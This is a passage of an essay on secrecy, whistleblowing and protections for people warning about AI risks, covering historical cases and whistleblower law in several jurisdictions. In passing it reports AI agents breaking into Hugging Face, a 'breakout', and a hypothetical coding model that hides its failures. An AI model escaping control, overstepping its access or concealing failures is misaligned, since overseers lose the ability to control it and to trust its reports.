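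Warren did not estimate how likely the annihilation was. Without an estimate, his argument could justify suppressing almost anything with a conceivable link to a catastrophe, including a good deal of AI safety research. The same argument can also favour publication, because if a researcher's article might help prevent a catastrophe, wrongly blocking it could lead to an enormous loss.

The injunction held for six months and failed because other people could do what Morland had done. By suing, the government also confirmed to foreign weapons designers that the article was roughly right. Morland could have made his political argument without the design, but he thought readers would not believe how little secrecy was achieving unless he published it.

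### James Doyle at Los Alamos

James Doyle, a political scientist, had worked at Los Alamos since 1997, where his work included studying how to verify cuts in nuclear stockpiles. In his spare time he wrote an article that called nuclear deterrence a myth and argued for eliminating nuclear weapons, which was also President Obama's stated goal. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation, obtained an internal laboratory review of what happened next. Laboratory rules did not require Doyle to submit private work for a secrecy check, but he did, and the reviewers cleared the article. Doyle said that a senior manager told him at a meeting to balance the draft with arguments in favour of nuclear weapons. His supervisor, who was also there, recalled that nobody raised a concern about secrets.

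The journal *Survival* put the article online on 1 February 2013. Doyle's superior, Scott Gibbs, said that within a week a scientist in the laboratory's weapons directorate and a congressional committee staffer had both suggested that it might contain classified information. On 7 February three trained reviewers told the laboratory's chief classification officer that they had found none. He overruled them and declared the article secret.

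Los Alamos did not try to have the article withdrawn, according to the journal's editor. But it ordered Doyle to bring in his home computer so that security staff could delete his drafts, and it suspended his clearance for a month because he at first refused. It later withdrew his separate access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes. Mark Zaid, Doyle's lawyer, said that Doyle could have appealed against a formal revocation but could not challenge the laboratory's decision to stop sponsoring his access.

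Doyle spent about 18 months trying to get the classification reversed. The laboratory dismissed him on 8 July 2014, one day after the Center for Public Integrity asked the Energy Department's nuclear agency about the dispute. Doyle said the laboratory was punishing him for his views. The Federation of American Scientists, which supports arms control, agreed and asked the energy secretary to intervene, according to Physics Today (2014).

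The laboratory told Doyle that his dismissal was part of a round of layoffs, and its officials later said that budget concerns were the only reason. His retired supervisor partly supported this account, saying that funding for Doyle's expertise had become hard to find. Gibbs said that the complaints he heard were about secrets, not Doyle's opinions. The Energy Department's head of classification found the decision to classify the article reasonable, and a State Department office agreed that it contained classified information. The internal review found that everyone had acted in good faith, though it called the confusion over the rules "an unacceptable situation".

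Several former White House officials said they saw nothing secret in the article. Two government offices disagreed, and Gibbs said the government had long been divided over whether the material should be classified. The classification may therefore have been defensible, even if someone raised the issue for political reasons. The timing of the dismissal looks bad, but a layoff usually takes longer than a day to arrange, and 17 months had passed since the article appeared.

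In September 2014, the Center for Public Integrity reported that a senior Energy Department official had asked the department's inspector general to examine the dismissal. In 2015 the inspector general found that the classification officer had misclassified information in at least six incidents, according to Fox News. The findings cast doubt on the officer's judgement, but the auditors did not report any case in which he had classified too much, so the findings do not show that he was wrong about Doyle's article.

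Doyle had asked for and received permission to publish the article, but this did not protect him from dismissal. Afterwards he would not name the article to a reporter, in case doing so broke his secrecy agreement, even though it was publicly available. Laboratory and department officials responded by urging staff to submit for review everything they write on subjects related to their work, including what they write at home.

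### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

Governments did most of the research in cryptography, the mathematics of codes, until the mid-1970s, when university researchers began publishing methods that now protect much of the internet. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had no obvious power to stop them from publishing. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote from his home address to an engineering society about to host a cryptography conference. He warned that the society and the speakers might be prosecuted under arms export law. The agency's director denied any part in the letter.

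Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who planned to speak, consulted the university's lawyer, who thought the talks were legal. But the lawyer also told him that if a court found him guilty, "we can't go to jail for you", Hellman recalled in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). Hellman presented his two students' work for them to reduce their legal risk, and nobody prosecuted him.

In 1978 the US Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his own encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. The office gave no reason or end date, and it withdrew the order about two months later, after protests.

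Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, tried to get a law on cryptography modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but it had no political support, so he turned to voluntary methods. A study group that included academics and the NSA's chief lawyer recommended that authors send their papers to the agency when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counted about 46 papers handled this way. The NSA objected to two and settled both cases with the authors.

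This is a much better record than Davida, a member of the study group, had feared. He dissented from its report because he thought a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. But the 46 papers came from authors willing to cooperate, so the low rate of objections may not have held for everyone else. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper could slip through. The scheme lasted about a decade and collapsed as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

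Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would suit other sciences. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and a reviewing agency that understood them. A wider study published in the same year found that pursuing security through secrecy would slow science enough to harm national security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

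Inman later told Stanford Magazine that if he faced the same decision now, he would be more interested in how quickly researchers could make strong encryption available. Hellman said he would still have done most of what he did, but admitted that he had listened to his ego at the time and had not asked what was right.

### The cryptography pause of 2026

In July 2026, companies were still publishing this kind of research freely. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

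VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had been talking privately with the government since the summer. Officials asked them to pause the work, partly because they feared China would steal it.

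On 2 December the NSA publicly urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The New York Times reported the next day that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their research at the agency's request. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, cited two anonymous sources who said Google had paused too. One of them said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. VandeHei was less sure that all the companies had complied.

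In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to the statement, the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries, and they did not mention a pause.

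They did cite Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), an essay published the day before. Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, welcomed coordination with security agencies and accepted that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use. But she distinguished careful disclosure from slowing discovery itself. In her view, people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She disclosed in the essay that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

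Her distinction also helps in judging public warnings. A company that delays publishing a method of attack still knows about the danger and can tell people to protect themselves, as the NSA did in December, but a company that stops looking may never learn of the danger. Delay also prevents outside experts from checking how serious the weaknesses are. Engineers can repair an ordinary software flaw in weeks and then publish the details. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so the affected systems must be replaced worldwide, and the evidence could stay secret for years.

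The Reuters sources said the NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and let the agency see significant findings first. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thought the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

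VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, and that the NSA's scrutiny of them was "like a secret regulatory regime". He thought the government's approach to encryption was smart. But if he is right about the models, the government considered at least one too dangerous to release, and some company staff know this while customers don't.

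### The bird flu papers

Biologists had argued over a similar problem in 2011 and 2012, but mostly in public. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. By then, H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. The two groups' results suggested that it might evolve to spread between people.

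In December 2011 a US government advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions of two studies that had made bird flu more transmissible between mammals, but omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding. Supporters of redaction feared that a terrorist or a careless laboratory would copy the experiments. Opponents answered that health officials needed the list of mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. In January 2012 a group of 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause eventually lasted about a year.

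Redaction proved hard to carry out. Many people agreed that qualified scientists should receive the full papers privately, but nobody had a workable system for choosing those scientists and sending them the details. A World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication in February. In March the advisory board looked at revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could publish. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

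The papers were delayed by about half a year, but throughout that time the public knew that they existed, roughly what the scientists had found, and why experts disagreed about the details. The public knew this because the scientists worked at universities and had already talked about their results. When a company's reviewers block a paper, outsiders usually know too little to debate the decision.

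The bird flu case also shows that officials can warn about a result while keeping secret the details needed to reproduce it, at least for a time. An official could say "this virus may be a few mutations from spreading between people" without listing the mutations. An equally short warning about AI would often be less convincing, because scientists agree much more about what a ferret experiment means than about what a model's behaviour in a test means.

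### Canadian federal scientists

From about 2007, Canadian government departments increasingly required scientists to send journalists' questions to communications staff. In 2011 Kristi Miller, a fisheries scientist, published a paper in *Science* on why salmon were dying in a British Columbia river. Officials in the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, would not let her give interviews about it.

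The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, the scientists' union, commissioned a survey in June 2013 to find out how common such restrictions were. The polling company Environics invited 15,398 federal scientists, researchers and engineers to take part online, and 4,069 (26%) did. The union published the results as *The Big Chill*.

Because 74% of those invited did not reply, the results could differ a lot from the experience of federal scientists as a whole. Scientists whose managers had blocked an interview had more reason to reply, while those afraid of their managers might have avoided the survey. The pollsters gave a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, but that covers only chance, not bias from who chose to reply. The table shows how far the true figures could have been from the published ones if none or all of those who did not reply would have given the same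 answer.

| Answer | Share of those who replied | If no non-respondent agreed | If every non-respondent agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not speak freely to the media about their work | 90% | 24% | 97% |
| Could not publicly raise concerns about a harmful departmental decision without censure or retaliation | 86% | 23% | 96% |
| Had been prevented from answering a question from the media or public in the past five years | 37% | 10% | 83% |
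| Had been asked to leave out or alter information for non-scientific reasons | 24% | 6% | 80% |

The extremes are unlikely, but even 6% is nearly 1,000 people who said someone had asked them to change their work for non-scientific reasons. Some may have misread ordinary editing, though it would be surprising if nearly all had. The survey is therefore good evidence that interference happened many times, but not a reliable measure of the exact rate.

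The 90% and 86% mostly measure what scientists believed they could do, while the 37% and 24% measure what had happened to them. A chilling effect would produce this kind of gap, because many more people would hold back than managers had stopped. But a scientist who knew the rule and never tried to speak would also be counted in the 90% and not the 37%, and her belief would be correct. Half of those who replied also said they knew of cases where political interference had compromised health, safety or the environment. That figure doesn't show how many cases there were, because hundreds of people may have had the same one in mind.

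The policy changed after the 2015 election, when the new government announced within days of taking office that its scientists could speak to the media about their work. The union then negotiated a contract clause giving its members a right "to express themselves on science and their research" without being official spokespeople, subject to the public service's code of ethics. The clause protects scientists better than the announcement, which a minister could withdraw, because they can bring a grievance if it is breached. In 2018 the government also issued a model scientific integrity policy for departments to adopt.

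When the union repeated its survey in 2017, 53% of those who replied still felt unable to speak freely to the media, down from 90% in 2013. Many members still had the same managers, and a new rule does not immediately convince staff that it is safe to use it. The drop is large enough that much of it was probably real, although members pleased with the new government may have been more willing to reply than they were in 2013.

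### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

In several of these cases, officials justified secrecy by pointing to technical details, but the secrecy also covered arguments. Szilard's petition contained no bomb design, and Doyle's article was about policy. AI researchers face the same problem when a company treats both a test and a manager's decision to ignore the resulting warning as confidential. Doyle's dismissal also resembles the OpenAI dismissals in October 2026, because in both cases the employer gave an ordinary reason that outsiders had too little information to check.

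But most AI researchers work for private companies. To stop *The Progressive* from publishing, the American government had to persuade a judge, and the magazine could invoke the First Amendment. An AI company's staff agree to confidentiality when they are hired, and the company doesn't need a judge's permission to dismiss someone who breaks that agreement. The Canadian remedy would also be harder to copy, because Canadian scientists had a union to negotiate for them, and voters could replace the government that employed them.

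AI has no equivalent of the born-secret rule, so a company researcher who publishes an alarming test result normally risks her job and a lawsuit but not prison. The reported NSA proposals would bring the rules for cryptography at AI companies closer to those for nuclear research. Similar rules could follow for other dangerous capabilities, although officials would find it harder to define "AI research" than bomb design.

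AI researchers can also change jobs much more easily than the physicists at Los Alamos in 1945, who had nowhere else to do the same work. Someone who leaves an AI company today can join a competitor, a nonprofit evaluator or a government institute, so she has less to fear from dismissal. She takes her knowledge with her but remains bound by her contracts, so a worrying finding may spread quickly through the field in private conversation without ever reaching the public.

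Delay does more harm when a field moves quickly. The hydrogen bomb design that Morland described dated from the early 1950s, so six months made little difference to anyone's understanding of the danger. A six-month wait for the details of a flu virus was more serious, though the virus stored in the laboratory did not change in that time. If a warning about an AI model is delayed by six months, the company may already have replaced the model.

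Public access to models is the largest difference, and it mostly helps the person giving the warning. Nobody outside the government could test an atomic bomb to see whether Franck was right. More than a billion people can use AI models, and many of them can run their own tests or download and examine an open-weight model. If Ines says that a coding model on sale hides its failures, a university researcher can check within the week without seeing any confidential logs. The researcher could not check a model that the company uses only internally, so the public would still depend on Ines, much as it once depended on the physicists in Chicago.

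## The case for a right to warn and what whistleblower law protects

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo et al., 2024), asking the industry to protect insiders who warn the public about risks. TIME reported that eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

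The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks that nobody else knows. They said the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments, no duty to share it with the public, and financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, current and former staff were among the few people who could hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising a concern with anyone except the company that might be ignoring it. The signatories also argued that whistleblower law did not help much, because it focuses on illegal conduct and many AI risks come from legal conduct.

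The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as staff protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
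4. They would not retaliate against anyone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth commitment goes furthest because it covers confidential facts. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, so an employee who waited a week for a reply from a company hotline could consider it a failure while the company still considered it adequate.

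### Private knowledge and newer duties to share it

Few people dispute that AI companies know more than they publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. But some of this knowledge is dangerous, and nobody can withdraw a test transcript once it is published. The letter's third commitment makes an exception for trade secrets but not for hazardous information. For example, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards may be very useful to a criminal even if it has no value to a rival company.

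This is a good reason to limit what a warning contains, but a weak reason to forbid warnings altogether. A sensible rule might protect general statements to the press and let researchers send the full evidence to an official who can keep it secure.

The claim about weak duties is more out of date. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or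 serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Under these duties, companies now have some obligations to the public, which arguably answers the letter. But companies write the summaries themselves and may redact them to protect trade secrets or security. Reports on incidents and internal models are exempt from California's public records law. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident also require actual harm, so a near miss often does not count. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Late amendments cut this maximum from $10 million and made the risk assessments of internally used models confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

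Enforcing the ban on misleading statements also depends on insiders. If a company publishes a reassuring summary of alarming test results, only someone who has seen the results can tell that the summary is misleading. Disclosure laws therefore give staff more to report and give outsiders a published statement to compare with what staff say.

Voluntary disclosure has a mixed record. According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Sam Altman said of the company's delays in disclosing incidents, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." An incident with an outside victim will often become public even if the lab doesn't disclose it, but a bad test result has no victim to report it.

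### Candour and mistaken alarms

Making staff responsible for holding a company to account could harm its safety work. A good safety review needs people to write down half-formed worries, many of which will turn out to be wrong. If anyone who reads them might send them to a newspaper, managers may invite fewer people to meetings and write less down. The company would then make worse decisions, and investigators would find less evidence of how it made them.

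The letter partly answers this by asking staff to use internal processes first. Managers can also make leaks less likely by taking concerns seriously. But some managers will become more guarded even if they behave well, and nobody appears to have measured how large this effect would be at an AI company.

Mistaken alarms are a harder problem. Suppose 200 employees see the evidence on a model that is safe, and each has a 2% chance of misreading it and going to the press. If they judge independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 98%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever has the most extreme judgement, even if most members are careful. Real colleagues talk to each other, which would usually lower the figure.

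Suppose the employees have to take their concerns to three experts who decide by majority, each with the same 2% chance of error. The chance of a false alarm falls to about 0.1%. But if each expert recognises a real danger only 70% of the time, the panel will dismiss about 22% of real dangers. The fourth commitment would let an employee go public after such a dismissal, but also after the panel had correctly dismissed a mistaken concern, because she could not tell the two cases apart. The panel would still help, since some employees would change their minds after hearing its reasons.

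The acceptable risk of false alarms depends on how much harm they do. A company can answer a mistaken story by releasing evidence, though it may lose sales in the meantime and the public may pay less attention to the next warning. Missing a real catastrophe would be far worse, but that comparison alone would justify any alarm, so an employee should also have to show that she had reasonable grounds.

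### Contracts and lawful dangers

Contracts now restrict employees' criticism of their companies less than they did when the letter appeared. Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since dropped many such terms. Confidentiality agreements remain, and companies can fairly object that an exception to them for "risk" would let an employee publish a valuable training method because she thinks it is dangerous.

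Some facts matter to the public whether or not they are trade secrets. Christopher Wylie, a former employee of Cambridge Analytica, described how the data firm had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target voters with political adverts. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) called Wylie one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement, and noted that federal inquiries followed. Katyal sees whistleblower protection as one remedy for corporate secrecy about algorithms. A law can serve this purpose without making trade secrets public if it lets staff disclose them to officials in confidence.

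The letter's last premise, that the law protects reports of crimes but not of lawful dangers, raises the question of who should decide what is too dangerous. An employer can argue that legislators decide which risks are acceptable, and that an employee who objects to a lawful product is disagreeing with the legislators. Disputes about illegality are also easier to settle than disputes about danger, because people can consult the text of the law.

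Legislators have protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even when no one has broken a law. Staff at private companies have less protection. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July 2026 breakout and warned a government body beforehand. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee, because the danger existed before anyone had broken a law.

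Newer laws have also made some reckless conduct illegal. Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety framework has broken the law, and its employees can report that. But the company writes the framework, so if it sets lax limits, its staff will have fewer violations to report.

### Who may hear a protected report

The table compares the main laws as they stood in early December 2026. All are in force except the federal AI bill, which is a proposal.

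| Law | Whom it covers | Which concerns count | Who may receive the report | The press? | Does it override contracts? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address critical safety risks | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the Act's AI rules | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, certain colleagues | No | Yes, for those recipients | Court orders and legal fees; damages unclear |
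| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees; individual contractors | Lawbreaking; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies | No | Not expressly | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees, defined broadly | Lawbreaking; substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Government agencies, supervisors, directors | No | Overrides policies against reporting lawbreaking to government | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
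| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law; poor responses to serious dangers; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | No | Yes | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| US securities law | Anyone reporting to the SEC; employees for retaliation claims | Possible securities violations | The SEC; in some cases managers and Congress | No | Yes, for reports to the SEC | Fines on the company; reinstatement and back pay |
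| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, former staff, job applicants | Breaches of listed EU laws and of the AI Act | Employer, national authorities, EU bodies | Yes, on conditions | Yes | Set by each country |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees, agency staff, some contractors | Lawbreaking; danger to health or safety; cover-ups | Employer, lawyer, designated regulators | Yes, on stricter conditions | Yes | Uncapped compensation, interim orders |

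Every American law in the table protects reports to officials, and most also protect reports to managers. None protects a private-sector employee who takes concerns to a newspaper or to a private safety group such as METR, which OpenAI's dismissed researchers had worked with.

### California

SB 53 protects employees only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The Legislature's own list of changes includes removing contractors from coverage. Luskin (2025) pointed out in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the Act also leaves out consultants, outside auditors and company staff whose work does not directly address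 these risks.

An engineer who finds an alarming result while repairing a database probably gets no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. He can still use California's older whistleblower law, which covers all employees who report lawbreaking to the government or a manager. He is therefore about as well protected as a safety researcher if the company has broken its own framework, but less protected if the framework allowed the release.

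The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gave harmful medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would not qualify, because no single incident would be large enough.

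Luskin argued that whistleblowers would have to show more than good faith, and that companies would use the definition to prolong lawsuits. The second point is persuasive. As for good faith, the Act requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. An employee therefore need not prove that the catastrophe would have happened, but she does need reasonable grounds for each part of the long definition.

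The rules on proof favour the employee. She has to show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding. Luskin noted that the Act does not specify back pay or damages and, unlike the proposed federal bill, does not void arbitration agreements.

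Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and show disclosures to officers and directors every quarter, except for anyone accused in them. This resembles the letter's second commitment, but its disclosures go only to the company. Staff can separately report to the attorney general, who may pass the report to other parts of government. The public may still never learn what an employee reported, because the report is exempt from public records requests and the attorney general's annual summaries, which start in 2027, will contain only anonymised totals.

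### New York, Illinois and the federal bill

New York and Illinois have new AI safety laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act mainly regulates what developers must disclose, and developers' staff rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues call New York an exception among states because that law covers dangers as well as lawbreaking. Illinois is also an exception, since it has protected reports of "substantial and specific" dangers since January 2025. Neither state requires that the danger threaten 50 people. New York normally expects an employee to try to notify her employer before going to a public body, but waives this in some cases, including imminent and serious danger.

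The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect whistleblowers across the country, including former staff and contractors. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced it in May 2025. It would cover reports of breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, and "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. No contract could waive these rights, and employers could not force staff into arbitration first.

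Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", because an employee would have to show both a danger and an inadequate response to it. A company could point to almost any response in its defence. The bill eases this problem by protecting someone who "reasonably believes" there was a violation, but a researcher often cannot see what her managers have done about a risk.

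Gitau and colleagues also found that the bill leaves out most outside evaluators. Someone at a nonprofit who tests a company's model may see the company misreport the results, but is neither its employee nor its contractor. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They also want the bill to protect equity and visas explicitly. They cite self-reported pay data suggesting that equity makes up 44% to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic, so double back pay based on salary alone could leave a whistleblower worse off. Back pay also comes too late for a foreign researcher who has to leave the country when she loses her job.

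They would protect disclosures to the public if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They call such protection "unprecedented in the US". That is broadly true for employees of private companies, but federal employees already have some protection. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that his agency was removing marshals from overnight flights. The agency fired him, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because only a regulation, not a statute, had prohibited the disclosure.

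A tester at CAISI may therefore have more protection than a researcher at OpenAI for telling a newspaper about a danger. That protection would not cover classified information, and the Trade Secrets Act might remove it for a developer's confidential results.

The federal bill has support but has made little progress. Twenty-two groups wrote to the Senate committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still showed it in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, contains its own whistleblower section. None of these appears to have become law by early December. Bills still pending when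 this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

A narrower bill, the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (BillTrack50, 2026), has moved faster. The Senate passed it in May, and Newsroom America reported that it was listed for the House floor on 30 November. It would protect contractors, as well as their employees, when they report wrongdoing on federal contracts and grants. It might help an AI tester paid by the Pentagon but would not help one working on a purely commercial model.

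### The 2024 securities complaint

In the United States, the SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from hindering a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The agency does not have to show that the contract stopped anyone from speaking. It has also applied the rule to privately held companies. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, an energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

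OpenAI whistleblowers relied on this rule in July 2024. In a letter to the SEC obtained by The Washington Post, they said OpenAI's agreements had required staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. They asked the agency to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty.

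The complaint was a strong use of the rule because it concerned the contracts themselves, which the SEC could read. The rule is less useful for warnings about AI. Releasing a dangerous model is not by itself a securities violation, but telling investors that the model had passed its safety tests when managers knew it had failed could be. An employee could then report the false statement and describe the danger as part of the evidence.

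Someone who reports a securities violation to the SEC can sue over retaliation and seek double back pay. In larger cases, the agency also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to copy the SEC's rule against impeding reports. As drafted, the bill would do more for an employee who speaks despite an NDA than for one who stays silent because of it.

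### Europe and Britain

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects nearly anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, their staff and job applicants. A whistleblower can report inside the organisation or go straight to the authorities. If she reports with reasonable grounds and then suffers a detriment, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. She is also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

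The directive protects public disclosure in two main situations. A researcher may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that the authorities are unlikely to deal with it, or that she would face retaliation for reporting to them. These protections come closer to the letter's fourth commitment than any American law does, and they set a deadline for the authorities to act, which the letter lacked.

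The EU whistleblower directive protects an employee only if there is a breach of EU law, or reasonable grounds to suspect one. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a reckless release in Europe may well be illegal. If the developer has met its duties and an employee thinks the law is too weak, the directive does not protect her. It also leaves the rules on classified information to national law.

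Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects disclosures about dangers as well as legal breaches. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm, such as that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal read "likely", in a neighbouring part of the section, as more probable than not. That reading seems to exclude a warning about a 1% chance of catastrophe. A worker could answer that the danger has to be likely, not the injury, and that people exposed to a 1% chance of death are already in danger. Tribunals have not settled this question for AI.

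Protection depends on whom the worker tells. Reports to the employer qualify most easily. A report to a designated regulator must concern something the regulator oversees, and the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. Britain has no general AI regulator, so telling UK AISI usually falls under the same strict rules as telling a newspaper, though a tribunal would more readily find a disclosure to AISI reasonable.

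For the law to protect a disclosure to a newspaper, the worker must also not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. Normally, she must first have raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or, if no regulator covers the subject, a cover-up. She doesn't need to have reported the matter first or to have such a fear if the problem is "exceptionally serious". A contract cannot prevent a protected disclosure, but a disclosure that breaks the Official Secrets Act does not qualify for protection.

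British law also requires a protected warning to be specific, while a typical NDA is more likely to prohibit specific warnings than vague ones. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure needs enough specific facts to tend to show the wrongdoing. A researcher who says only "I am worried about this model" seldom breaks a confidentiality agreement but gets no protection. Adding that the model's safeguards failed in 15% of tests probably breaks the agreement, but the disclosure may then qualify for protection that overrides it.

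### Three people tell a newspaper

A hypothetical company tests whether its new model will give expert-level help with making a dangerous virus. The safeguards fail in 30 of 200 attempts, or 15%. The company's published framework allows a failure rate of up to 20%, so the company accurately announces that the model met its standard and releases it. The release is lawful everywhere. Three people think the 20% limit is reckless: Ines, a safety researcher in California; Owen, an employee in London; and Marta, a self-employed tester in California. Each gives a newspaper the 15% figure but not the prompts.

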